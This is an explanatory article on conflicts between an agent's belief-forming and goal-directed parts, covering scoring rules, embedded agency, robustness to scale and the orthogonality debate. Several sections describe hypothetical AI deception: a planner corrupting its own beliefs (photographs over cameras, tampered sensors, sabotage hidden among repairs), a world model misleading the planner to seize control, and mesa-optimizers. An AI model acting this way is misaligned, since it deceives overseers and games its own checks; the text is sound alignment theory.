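# Conflicts between an agent's epistemic and goal-directed subsystems

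## What are the epistemic and goal-directed parts of an agent?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a person planning a journey and a chess program. Theorists often divide an agent into two parts. The epistemic subsystem forms and corrects the agent's beliefs, and is judged by how accurate they are. The goal-directed subsystem, sometimes called the instrumental subsystem, chooses what to do, and is judged by how well the agent reaches its goal. Accurate beliefs usually help an agent reach its goal, but when they don't, the two subsystems can conflict.

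The subject belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent, and to decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### The components of a planner

In *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer lsusr divides a planning agent into a causal model of the world, a function that ranks states of the world, and a search that uses both to choose an action.

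The causal model is usually called a world model. It represents how things are and how they respond to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, just as a rail map can ignore hills. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model more strictly, as an estimate, within a fixed margin of error, of the probability that a given action in the present state will lead to a given next state.

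The ranking is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. The world model belongs to the epistemic subsystem, while the utility function and the search belong to the goal-directed one. They meet in the calculation of expected value, the average utility of an option with each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

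The sum runs over every state s that the world might be in. P(s) is the probability that the world model gives to that state, and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in it. (Where the action itself changes the odds, the probability of s given a replaces P(s).)

Suppose that someone leaving home puts the chance of rain at 0.3. She rates a dry walk with free hands at 10, a dry walk with an umbrella at 8, a rainy walk under the umbrella at 7 and a soaking at 0. Then:

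- Taking the umbrella: 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7
- Leaving it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

She should take it. If she had put the chance of rain at 0.2, the figures would have been 7.8 and 8.0, and she should have left it behind. Lowering her estimate of the chance of rain by 0.1 changes what she should do, even though her preferences stay the same.

The search is trivial here because there are only two options. A planner looking six steps ahead with ten options at each step faces a million plans and needs shortcuts. A commenter on lsusr's essay suggests comparing actions under only the most probable hypothesis about the world. This works if utility varies little across the hypotheses that are still plausible. It fails in the umbrella example because the most probable hypothesis is a dry day, when leaving the umbrella has a utility of 10 and taking it has a utility of 8, so the comparison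 ignores the possibility of getting soaked.

*Knowledge and Action* (2008), an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, describes maximizing expected utility as a standard picture of rational action. On that picture, whether a choice is rational depends only on the agent's degrees of belief and its utilities, not on whether the beliefs amount to knowledge. Someone who acts on a badly wrong forecast may therefore still act rationally, and the forecast itself has to be judged by a different measure.

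### How to score a belief

Meteorologists worked on this problem early. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters could game the scoring systems of his day by "hedging", or issuing whatever forecast would score well instead of what they thought would happen. He proposed a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result. For a stated probability p, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not.

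Why this removes the reason to hedge takes one line of algebra. Let the event have a true chance f. The expected loss from reporting p is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = p² − 2fp + f

which is the same as (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The second term does not depend on the report. The first is never negative and reaches zero only at p = f, so the forecaster does best on average by reporting the true chance. A rule that used the plain distance between report and result would lack this property: a forecaster who believed that the chance of rain was 0.3 would do best under it by reporting zero.

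Brier's own figures fit the formula. In his example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would score 0.42 by reporting 0.3 every time and 0.44 by reporting 0.2 every time. These scores are double the formula's 0.21 and 0.22 because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which honest reporting alone could not have achieved. The forecasters had some skill in telling wet periods from dry ones.

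In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting F when the observation comes from the distribution F. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Brier's rule is strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a systematic way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s, and also a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

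The algebra treats f as fixed while p varies. This is reasonable for a forecast of rain, but it fails if the report affects whether the event happens, as a published warning of a bank run might.

### Direction of fit

When a belief doesn't match the world, the remedy is to change the belief, whereas the usual remedy for an unmet goal is to change the world. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit and trace it to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the man bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote.

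In *Where Did It Come From?*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2022) recounts that late twentieth-century philosophers mostly explained intentional action by pairing beliefs with desires. Decision theory formalized that pairing, with probabilities for beliefs and utilities for desires. Belief was supposed to fit the mind to the world, and desire to fit the world to the mind. Williamson built an analogy on this contrast, in which action stands to desire as knowledge stands to belief. A belief can match the facts by luck, and a desire can come true by luck. The believer has knowledge when the belief matches the facts because everything went well in the process that led to it, and the agent has acted when the desire comes true because everything went well in the process that followed from it.

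Williamson later refined this in *Knowing and Believing, Acting and Intending*, a lecture at the Collège de France, by replacing desire with intention. His reason is that desires, like beliefs, are inputs to practical reasoning, while intentions and actions are its outputs. This makes it slightly awkward to divide an agent cleanly into two parts. The utility function, like the world model, is an input to the search, yet the usual division groups it with the search.

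Direction of fit also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a goal. For example, a sensible shopper changes his list if the shop has no butter.

### Functions and subagents

A subagent is a part of an agent that searches for ways to achieve an aim of its own. Something can perform a function without doing this. A pocket calculator usually meets its standard of success, which is to give correct sums, but nothing in it searches for ways to do so. If its owner presses the wrong key or ignores the display, the calculator does nothing about it.

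*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their environment, illustrates the difference with a system that builds houses. The system could search over staircase designs and take the best one, or it could create a subsystem whose sole aim is to get stairs built. This subsystem would have reason to favour any plan that yields more stairs, even one that spoils the house.

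Whether part of an agent is a subagent depends on the options it searches over. Forming beliefs usually involves searching for hypotheses that fit the data, so lsusr counts the process that updates the world model as an optimizer in its own right, but search alone does not make it a subagent. A curve-fitting program, for example, can vary only the curve, so it is not a subagent. A part that could also lower its error by changing the data or steering the events it predicts would be a subagent that aims at accuracy.

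Several commenters objected that lsusr had been too quick to treat a world model as a subagent. One called this a homunculus argument, which explains an agent by putting smaller agents inside it. Another argued that a world model that manipulated the rest of the system would need to contain a second, honest world model and its own means of choosing what to do. Demski and Garrabrant describe the epistemic and instrumental subsystems as separate agents with separate goals, but concede that this design is "not particularly realistic". The objections are reasons not to assume that every world model is a subagent, but they don't rule out that some designs or training processes could produce one that is.

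### Where the division comes from

In some systems, the designer chooses to separate the epistemic and goal-directed parts. An engineer can write one module that predicts the next state of the world and another that plans with those predictions, and can then test each module alone.

Other systems learn everything together. Another commenter on lsusr's essay raised the difficulty that this makes: if a trained system is a mass of numerical weights with no visible boundary between modelling and goal-seeking, it may be meaningless to ask which of the two is the cleverer. Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts under different goals can reconstruct a world model from its choices. Their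 method relies on either-or goals. Take a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or alert an engineer. If the robot is competent and sets off to find the engineer, its choice carries information about how likely the repair was to work, and enough choices of this kind yield an estimate of each transition probability P. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.22 for goals of up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals of up to 101, so longer plans require a better model. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a purely myopic agent, which pursues only the immediate results of its next action, reveal nothing useful about the transition probabilities.

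The proof assumes a finite world with unchanging rules, which the agent observes completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe their world incompletely, and shows that goals combining just two different subgoals are enough to establish it. Both results show that a capable long-range planner's behaviour encodes a model of its world, but not that the model is a separate part of the agent.

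The division may also exist only in an observer's description. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, such as where to draw its boundary and what to accept as a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so. An observer of a learning program built on a neural network could draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers. With the narrower boundary, the early layers, which an engineer might have called the epistemic part, belong to the environment.

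*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on the observer's perspective instead of being an objective feature of a system. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work, so the dispute is open. They do mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's way of choosing among frames, which is to prefer the description that best explains and predicts what the system does. By that test, attributing beliefs and goals is useful for a chess program but not for the broken thermostat.

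### Agents outside and inside their world

Much of the theory of rational agents concerns an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its world model is a weighted collection of all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI drops the programs that contradict what it has seen, averages future reward over the rest, and takes the action with the highest average. Total reward is its utility function, and the maximization is its search. AIXI is uncomputable, so no real computer could run it.

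Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic and compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can touch his brain. Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined channels for input and output, and she is too small to store a full model of her world. She can think about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

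AIXI's guarantees weaken when its environment contains agents as capable as itself. The guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. AIXI considers a broad class of computable processes, but AIXI itself falls outside that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses.

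Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct repair, letting the agent predict its own actions with the same machinery it uses for its observations. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, the repaired agent can fail to learn even a world that merely copies each action back to it. They do not know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the sequence of actions that causes this failure. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to sum to one lets it learn any deterministic world. They prefer a version called reflective AIXI, which expands the set of hypotheses to include the agent's own kind of computation, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

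AIXI's actions cannot damage its world model, because the model is outside the world. Emmy's model is part of the world, since her memory and senses are physical objects that she can improve or corrupt like anything else within her reach.

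## How can the two parts come into conflict?

An agent's epistemic and goal-directed subsystems can compete for resources, disagree about which action to take, or manipulate each other. The first two kinds of conflict arise even in simple machines, but theorists disagree about whether manipulation could happen.

### Resources, actions and manipulation

The two parts can compete for computing time and memory. A delivery robot, for example, might have one second to compute before each move. Its mapping program could spend the whole second improving its estimates of where the obstacles are, and its route planner could spend the whole second comparing routes, so any time given to one is taken from the other. A finer map also leaves less memory for candidate routes. If only accuracy mattered, the mapping program should always get more time and memory, even to chart a corridor that the robot will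 never use.

Conflicts over actions arise because the most informative action is often not the most useful one. David Manheim gave two examples in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), the forum version of a chapter of *Embedded Agency*. A self-driving car may not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles an hour usually injures or usually kills, but it should not hit pedestrians to find out. Similarly, a medical AI could keep trying an uncertain treatment until it knew exactly how well the treatment worked.

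Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients recovered on an established drug, and 4 of 10 on a new one. One more patient's result would change the established drug's estimated recovery rate from 60% to 60.04% or 59.94%, but would change the new drug's from 40% to about 45% or 36%. The epistemic subsystem would learn more from giving the next patient the new drug, but that patient has a better chance on the established one. Decision theorists call this a choice between exploring and exploiting. The conflict is milder if the goal covers future patients too, because they would benefit from what the doctors learn.

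Another commenter, bfinn, suggested looking for manipulation in companies, where middle managers sometimes alter the information that passes through them. If a firm pays its sales team according to the accounts department's figures, the team can earn more by selling more, or by persuading the accountants to book next year's orders early. Manipulation can also run the other way. If the firm judges its accountants only by their forecasts, they might talk the directors out of launching a new product, because sales of the old one are easier to predict.

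### A planner that fools its own beliefs

Demski and Garrabrant describe a "straw agent", a deliberately crude design in which the epistemic subsystem aims only at accurate beliefs. The goal-directed subsystem tracks its success only through those beliefs, so it can raise its estimated success either by improving the world or by corrupting the beliefs. A weak goal-directed subsystem may be unable to corrupt them, but if it becomes too capable relative to the epistemic subsystem, it may decide to do so.

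A cleaning robot can serve as an example. Suppose that its planner tries to maximize the number of rooms that the epistemic subsystem will believe to be clean in an hour's time. There are ten rooms, and honest work would clean six of them. The planner could instead spend the hour hanging a photograph of a clean room in front of each room's camera. Let q be the chance that the epistemic subsystem sees through the trick, in which case it counts no clean rooms. The expected counts are:

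- Cleaning: 6
- Hanging photographs: 10(1 − q)

The photographs are the better option whenever q is below 0.4. More convincing photographs from the planner lower q, and more careful camera checks by the epistemic subsystem raise it, so the outcome depends on the subsystems' relative abilities.

Demski and Garrabrant conclude that making the judge cleverer would not remove an agent's motive to take control of it, if the agent understood its situation. They consider an agent that learns from a reward signal, where the designers build the source of the reward into the agent as a sealed box. The box might be an intelligent subagent that works out what rewards people would want to give, and it could even punish attempts to tamper with it. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. For example, the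 number of rooms believed clean is a good guide to the number of clean rooms until something starts to optimize the first number.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Subsystem Alignment*, thought the design had a bigger flaw than its lack of realism, because the epistemic subsystem cannot observe the agent's actions. An epistemic subsystem that knew how the robot had spent the hour would be unlikely to believe the photographs. According to Shah, watching the actions is the easiest way to distinguish good behaviour from the use of a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

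In the example, showing the actions to the epistemic subsystem raises q, but perhaps not to 1. The record helps only if the epistemic subsystem can work out what the actions do, and a clever planner might hide one act of sabotage among a thousand routine repairs. Shah called his point a nitpick because it does not affect the general claim that subagents with different goals may compete.

### A world model that misleads the planner

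Demski and Garrabrant mention only in a footnote that an overly strong epistemic subsystem could also cause trouble. In *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, lsusr gives the epistemic subsystem equal weight, describing a planning agent as containing two optimizers. One updates the world model to match the world, and the other searches for ways to make the world match the utility function.

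The search picks actions by consulting the world model, so the model's predictions also affect the world. A sufficiently capable updater could exploit this by misleading the search into making a wrong prediction come true, instead of correcting the prediction. For example, if the model had wrongly predicted that a robot would be at the loading dock at noon, the updater could mark every other door as locked in the model so that the search would send the robot to the dock.

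lsusr thinks that the world model has the stronger position, since it controls what the search observes, while the search can reach the model only by changing the physical world. But a search that is much more capable than the model could do just that. It could tamper with the sensors or the memory until the model showed that the goal had been met, which is a form of wireheading. Making the search smarter therefore protects it from a deceptive model only up to a point, after which the search becomes the threat.

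When a reader of *Subsystem Alignment* asked how an overpowerful epistemic subsystem could be bad, Garrabrant gave a more careful account. He imagined a superintelligent agent that controls the map and wants to make it match the territory. The agent first alters the map slightly, sacrificing some short-term accuracy to trick whatever relies on the map into giving it more control. It then uses that control to make the territory more predictable, which could include destroying surprising things.

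Brier's penalty shows why a forecaster might benefit from misleading the planner. Even an honest forecaster expects a penalty of f(1 − f), where f is the event's true chance, and this is largest when f = 0.5. Suppose a forecaster faces such an event every day, so that its expected penalty is 0.25 a day if it is honest. One day it reports 0.9 instead, which adds (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, to that day's expected penalty. If the false report persuades the planner to hand over control, and the forecaster uses that control to reduce f to 0.01, its expected penalty falls to about 0.01 a day. That saves about 0.24 a day, so the first day at the lower penalty more than offsets the 0.16 added by the false report.

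A strictly proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it makes honesty the best policy only while f stays fixed.

Garrabrant doubted that anyone would build an epistemic subsystem with this goal. He thought a more realistic goal would be to find the most accurate map of some particular kind, or a map that no small change would improve. Both versions compare maps against a fixed territory, so neither rewards changing the territory. He worried that the goals are hard to tell apart at small scales. A weak system whose goal is to match map and territory by any means will improve the map, because it can't do much else. Designers who search for a system with the harmless goal might therefore find one with the dangerous goal. Even so, he considered the scenario "pretty unrealistic", and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction than to pursue the programmers'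 stated objective so faithfully.

### Robustness to relative scale

In both models, problems start when one part becomes more powerful than the other. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) calls a system robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. This differs from robustness to scaling up, where the whole system stays safe as it becomes more capable, and robustness to scaling down, where it fails gracefully if it is less capable than its designers expected.

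His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the verifier, it may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant add an example from machine learning, the generative adversarial network, in which two networks are trained against each other. One produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and the other tries to distinguish the imitations from the real data. If one gets too strong, training can fail because there is no longer a signal to learn from.

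In a system that is not robust to relative scale, improving one component can make the whole system worse. The cleaning robot works well with a mediocre planner, but if it gets a better planner and keeps the same epistemic subsystem, it stops cleaning and starts hanging photographs. Upgrading only the epistemic subsystem is not safe either, if Garrabrant and lsusr are right about what an overly powerful one might do.

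Robustness is hard to achieve, and Garrabrant allowed that people may have to depend on systems without much of it and be careful not to push them too far. Demski and Garrabrant ask for a good reason to think such a system is operating at the right scale. They also advise against an agent that relies on outsmarting its own intelligent parts, unless there is a strong explanation of why it will always succeed.

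People dispute how often the problem would arise. The forum user adamShimi, commenting on Garrabrant's post, saw no general reason to expect large differences in power between subsystems, especially when both learn by the same method. Another commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent because developers can often measure the parts' relative capabilities and have fairly good theoretical reasons to expect them to stay close. This commenter's own scheme only required that one more training update not make a model much better.

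A third commenter replied that this assumption is too weak if the game is asymmetric, since training could improve one side faster than the other. The second commenter agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting case. Predicting and planning are different tasks, so an agent with a world model and a planner is closer to the asymmetric case than to two copies of one program checking each other. Measuring the parts separately may not help much either. A developer can test how accurately the robot recognizes a clean room and how efficiently it plans a route, but neither test measures how well the planner can fool the cameras.

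### Are the parts really agents?

Demski and Garrabrant concede that their straw agent is unrealistic, but they give three reasons why an agent's parts might work against each other. First, splitting a large problem into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. Second, a part that works on a subgoal has to be simpler than the whole agent, so it may be unable to represent the whole goal. Third, its designer then has to give it a substitute goal, and it is hard to specify "do X" in a way that excludes "convince the rest of the system that I am doing X".

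The last reason is that designers don't always write the parts themselves. Machine learning researchers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write one directly. For a rich enough problem, the search might find a solution that is itself an optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant call this a mesa-optimizer and point out that its aim may differ from what the search selected for. A search for something that makes pizza might find an optimizer whose aim is to knead dough. Garrabrant's story about the epistemic subsystem is another example, in which the search selects for accuracy and finds an optimizer with a different aim.

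Shah questioned whether a part with a subgoal has to become a rival. It could pursue the subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. For example, when he writes a post, he aims to make it good, usually without thinking about how it serves his overall goals, but he doesn't recheck every word to make it as good as possible.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, made a similar point about machine learning models in commercial use. One of his models could only choose which of a set of items to show a user. He argued that not much could go wrong if someone replaced it with a superhuman intelligence but kept the same output channel. Manheim answered that a designer who cannot give a subsystem the full objective has a problem whether the subsystem is smart or dumb. That is true, but the two cases are not equally dangerous. A narrow output channel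 limits the damage, and many subsystems can work with one. A general world model is poorly suited to one because its output informs every decision the planner makes.

A more basic objection is that lsusr's model is a homunculus argument, meaning that it explains an agent's behaviour using smaller agents whose behaviour also needs explaining. When a commenter raised this objection, lsusr offered a "less homunculusy" version, in which an agent that is part of the world must optimize for a correct world model and an optimized world at the same time.

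The restated claim is easier to defend, but it implies much less. A delivery robot also has to satisfy two standards at once, and the only result is an argument about computing time. Nothing in the restatement implies that one part will deceive the other. (Another commenter denied that there need be two objectives at all, since an agent can seek accuracy merely as a subgoal of whatever else it wants.)

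In the most detailed objection, a commenter argued that a world model would need to contain a smaller agent in order to deceive the search. The commenter imagined an agent that wants paperclips, all of which are to its left. Its world model would rather go right, either because there is less to see there or because there is more, so it invents a horde of zombies on the left to make the search turn right. To do this, it has to keep track of the fact that there are no zombies, compare how various false pictures of the world would affect the search, and choose one. The "world model" therefore contains an honest world model and a planner of its own. If each smaller agent is built the same way, it contains still smaller agents, without end. The commenter called this "fractal AI" and added that, at the very least, it wastes computing power on imaginary zombies.

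This is a good objection to the idea that an ordinary world model will start to deceive simply because it becomes very accurate. Deception requires extra machinery, and an engineer who writes a prediction module has no reason to include it. The infinite regress argument is less convincing, because the planner inside the world model could use an honest model that is not an agent, which would end the regress. As Demski and Garrabrant write, intelligence must ultimately consist of non-intelligent parts.

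The objection also assumes that something has to plan the deception. Suppose a bank regulator tests a hundred forecasting programs and keeps the one with the best record. If published warnings can cause bank runs, a program that happens to be alarmist may bring about some of the failures it predicts and have them counted as correct forecasts. The regulator has then selected a misleading program that contains no planner and no honest model of the banks.

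The second-planner objection is much weaker against the straw agent, where the goal-directed subsystem is the deceiver. That subsystem is already a planner, and it does not need a secret world model because it can use the epistemic subsystem's predictions. The epistemic subsystem can accurately predict that it will believe a room is clean if someone puts a photograph in front of the camera, and a planner trying to maximize that future belief can act on the prediction. This reverses lsusr's view of which part has the advantage. To deceive the other part, a planner needs only a badly chosen goal and physical access to the agent's sensors or memory, while a world model needs a hidden planner or a selection process that happens to reward misleading predictions.

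### Does the conflict restrict an agent's goals?

lsusr drew a larger conclusion from the two-optimizer model, that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he held that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. A superintelligent machine could, for instance, care only about making paperclips.

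The researcher Stuart Armstrong concedes, in the online version of *General purpose intelligence*, that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent whose goal is to be an idiot would not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. Armstrong sets such goals aside and defends a narrower thesis. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists a similar qualification, that agents with desires about their own intelligence might alter it.

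lsusr argues that the exception is much wider than this. An agent that optimizes the physical world is part of that world, and so is its world model. If its search is capable enough, it will corrupt the model instead of improving the world, unless the utility function includes an instruction such as "don't break the world model". A very intelligent agent that acts on the real world must therefore have a utility function that protects its world model. lsusr accepts that the orthogonality thesis applies in full to an agent confined to a game such as chess, where no move can damage the player's mind.

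Some of the disagreement is about definitions. lsusr used Armstrong's paraphrase of Bostrom and took the orthogonality thesis to mean that goals and intelligence are independent. A commenter objected that Bostrom claimed only that they can be combined in principle, which is a much weaker claim. If intelligent agents tended to have certain goals, that would count against independence, but it would not show that some combinations are impossible. lsusr replied that the definition made no difference, because the argument was that an arbitrarily intelligent agent can pursue only certain goals.

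Another reply addresses the argument itself. Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips as counted by its paperclip-counting machinery. A weak agent might make paperclips, while a stronger one might trick the machinery into reporting an enormous number. The commenter pointed out that the stronger agent is still pursuing its original goal and achieves it more fully than the weak agent does. If the designers wanted real paperclips, they specified the wrong goal. A goal that referred to real paperclips would already give the agent a reason not to tamper with the count. The commenter suggested evaluating plans by how many real paperclips the agent's current, uncorrupted world model predicts they will produce, but warned that this might still miss something. A plan to fool the counter would score badly because the current model predicts very few paperclips from it.

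This reply succeeds against lsusr's claim. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to protect its world model, because it will make fewer paperclips if it loses track of where the wire is. An agent that wants postage stamps has the same reason. Protecting the model therefore doesn't favour either goal over the other, and it doesn't need a separate clause in the utility function. lsusr's footnote supports this by making an exception for an agent that is about to die and has no further use for its model. If protecting the model were a final goal, it would still matter to an agent that was about to die.

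According to the argument, if a goal refers to a reading inside the agent, such as a count, a reward or a belief, a less intelligent agent and a more intelligent one with that goal may do completely different things. Designers who test only the less intelligent agent could easily mistake its goal for a goal about the world.

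## Why would a coherent agent settle the conflict by expected value?

When the epistemic and goal-directed parts of an agent favour different actions, the standard recommendation in decision theory is to choose the action with the higher expected value. The argument is that an agent that trades accuracy against its goal at inconsistent rates could get more of one without giving up any of the other. An agent that avoids all such waste acts as if it had a single rate, and expected utility already includes the right rate.

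### Inconsistent trades waste value

Suppose an agent gives up 5 units of utility for one bit of information, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers seemed equally likely. Later it refuses to give up 2 units for an equally useful bit. If it had reversed both choices, it would have gained the same amount of information and kept 3 more units of utility.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, wants only to save as many lives as possible. A $100,000 dialysis machine would save three people, and a $1 million liver transplant would save one child. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more people by moving the money. If no such move would help, his choices must be consistent with some price per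 life, such as $500,000, where he accepts options that cost less and rejects those that cost more. Robert doesn't care about money itself. He has to weigh it against lives only because he can't spend the same dollar twice, and a robot has to weigh its computing time against its goals for the same reason.

Robert's choices may not determine an exact price. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and has none in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. Options that are large relative to his budget also complicate matters. With $4 million left, he can't pay $5 million to save 15 people, so he may have to spend the $4 million on saving 8, at a higher cost per life.

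The argument assumes that the agent wants more of both things. Yudkowsky describes a trader, Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and has 5 apples and 1 orange after three swaps. She seems to have lost 3 apples for nothing, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that all three swaps make sense if she dislikes fruit. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, the swaps raise the value of her holdings from −23 to −17.

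The two bits must also be equally useful. Learning whether a bridge is open is usually more useful to a driver than learning the colour of its railings, so an agent that gives up 5 units for the first fact and refuses to give up 2 for the second may be consistent.

### A single weight for accuracy

The second step extends this from pairs of trades to whole policies. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Suppose a delivery robot has three, with these average results:

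| Policy | Utility | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the dock | 10 | 0 |
| Look around briefly first | 8 | 3 |
| Survey the whole building first | 2 | 5 |

A policy is wasteful if another policy gives more utility or more accuracy and no less of the other. Economists call a policy that isn't wasteful Pareto-optimal, and all three of these policies are Pareto-optimal.

Now plot every attainable combination on a graph, with utility on one axis and accuracy on the other, and suppose that they form a convex set. This means that a straight line between any two attainable points never leaves the set, so its edge has no dents. Choose an unwasteful policy, which must lie on the upper right edge. Because the edge has no dents, a ruler can touch it at that point with the whole set on one side. Mathematicians call the ruler's edge a supporting line. Every point along it has the same value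 of

U(π) + λA(π)

where U(π) is the utility of policy π, A(π) is its accuracy, and λ is the number of units of utility that the line exchanges for one unit of accuracy. Points beyond the line have a higher value, but the agent can't reach any of them. The chosen policy therefore maximizes utility plus λ times accuracy.

With λ = 1, the robot's three policies score 10, 11 and 7, so the brief look wins. Driving straight there wins if λ is below about 0.67, and the full survey wins if λ is above 3.

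Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a result of this kind for a machine that acts on behalf of two people. They get a convex set by assuming that the machine can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow whichever policy the coin selects. For example, tossing a fair coin between the brief look and the full survey gives an average utility of 5 and an average accuracy of 4, halfway along the line between them. According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), each Pareto-optimal corner of the set is the best choice for some weights that are all above zero. The weights need to be positive because an agent that gave accuracy no weight might throw away information that it could have had without losing any utility.

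This step does not determine the weight. A robot that always drives straight to its destination and one that always surveys the building behave very differently, but neither is wasteful.

### Counting accuracy twice

The right weight to give accuracy depends on why the agent wants accurate beliefs. Usually it wants them as a means to something else, and then expected utility already includes their benefits.

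Suppose a robot can drive straight to a dock, with an expected utility of 9, or first stop at a window to see whether the dock is free, with an expected utility of 8. The second figure already includes the benefit of all the wasted trips that looking would prevent. If an engineer adds a bonus of 2 for being better informed, stopping scores 10 and the robot chooses to stop. It then loses an average of 1 unit of utility each time, because the engineer has double-counted the benefit of looking.

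A positive weight can make sense if U leaves something out. If U covers only today's deliveries, λ can represent how much today's observations will help with tomorrow's. In that case λ is an estimate of future utility, and it should be higher for facts the robot is likely to use.

Some agents also want knowledge for its own sake. An astronomer may want to know the age of a star even though nothing else depends on it. Knowing the age is then one of the outcomes she values, so it belongs in her utility function along with the other outcomes she weighs against it. Expected utility already includes it, and a separate bonus for knowledge would again count it twice.

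A commenter on *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* used similar reasoning when telling lsusr that accuracy can be merely a subgoal. An agent that wants to do something difficult also wants a better model of whatever affects its success. The commenter admitted that this explanation is incomplete, because the agent already needs a world model to work out that learning more would help. An engineer or a training process could supply that first model, and the subgoal would then explain why the agent goes on to improve it.

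Another commenter in the same discussion warned that an agent of this kind has no special respect for its own components and would sacrifice its world model if that looked like a good idea. The commenter preferred to ask what decision theory recommends rather than how to design the parts. lsusr thought decision theory was the wrong tool because it takes the hardest part of the problem as given, and complained that belief is poorly defined for a physical agent. This objection matters because the figures of 8 and 9 come from the agent's own world model, which may be wrong.

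### Budgets and strict priorities

An engineer could avoid the comparison by giving the epistemic part a fixed share of the robot's computing time, such as a tenth. This is simple to build and check, but it is usually wasteful. In a familiar building, the last second of mapping might save one second of driving, while in a new building an extra second might save twenty. Moving one second of mapping from the familiar building to the new one would save nineteen seconds of driving without using more computing time.

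The waste disappears if the robot has one budget for both buildings and can divide it freely. But to divide it well, the robot has to compare what a second of mapping is worth in each building, which is the comparison the budget was meant to avoid.

Another option is to give one part strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents that compare options by one quantity and use a second only to break ties. In the paper's example, an agent gives up a large reward to lower its chance of an unsafe outcome, but takes the larger reward when two routes are equally safe.

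Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from four conditions on preferences. One is continuity, which requires that if an outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent can drop continuity without being confused. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that such an agent can still maximize expected utility, but with utilities that are lists of numbers instead of single numbers.

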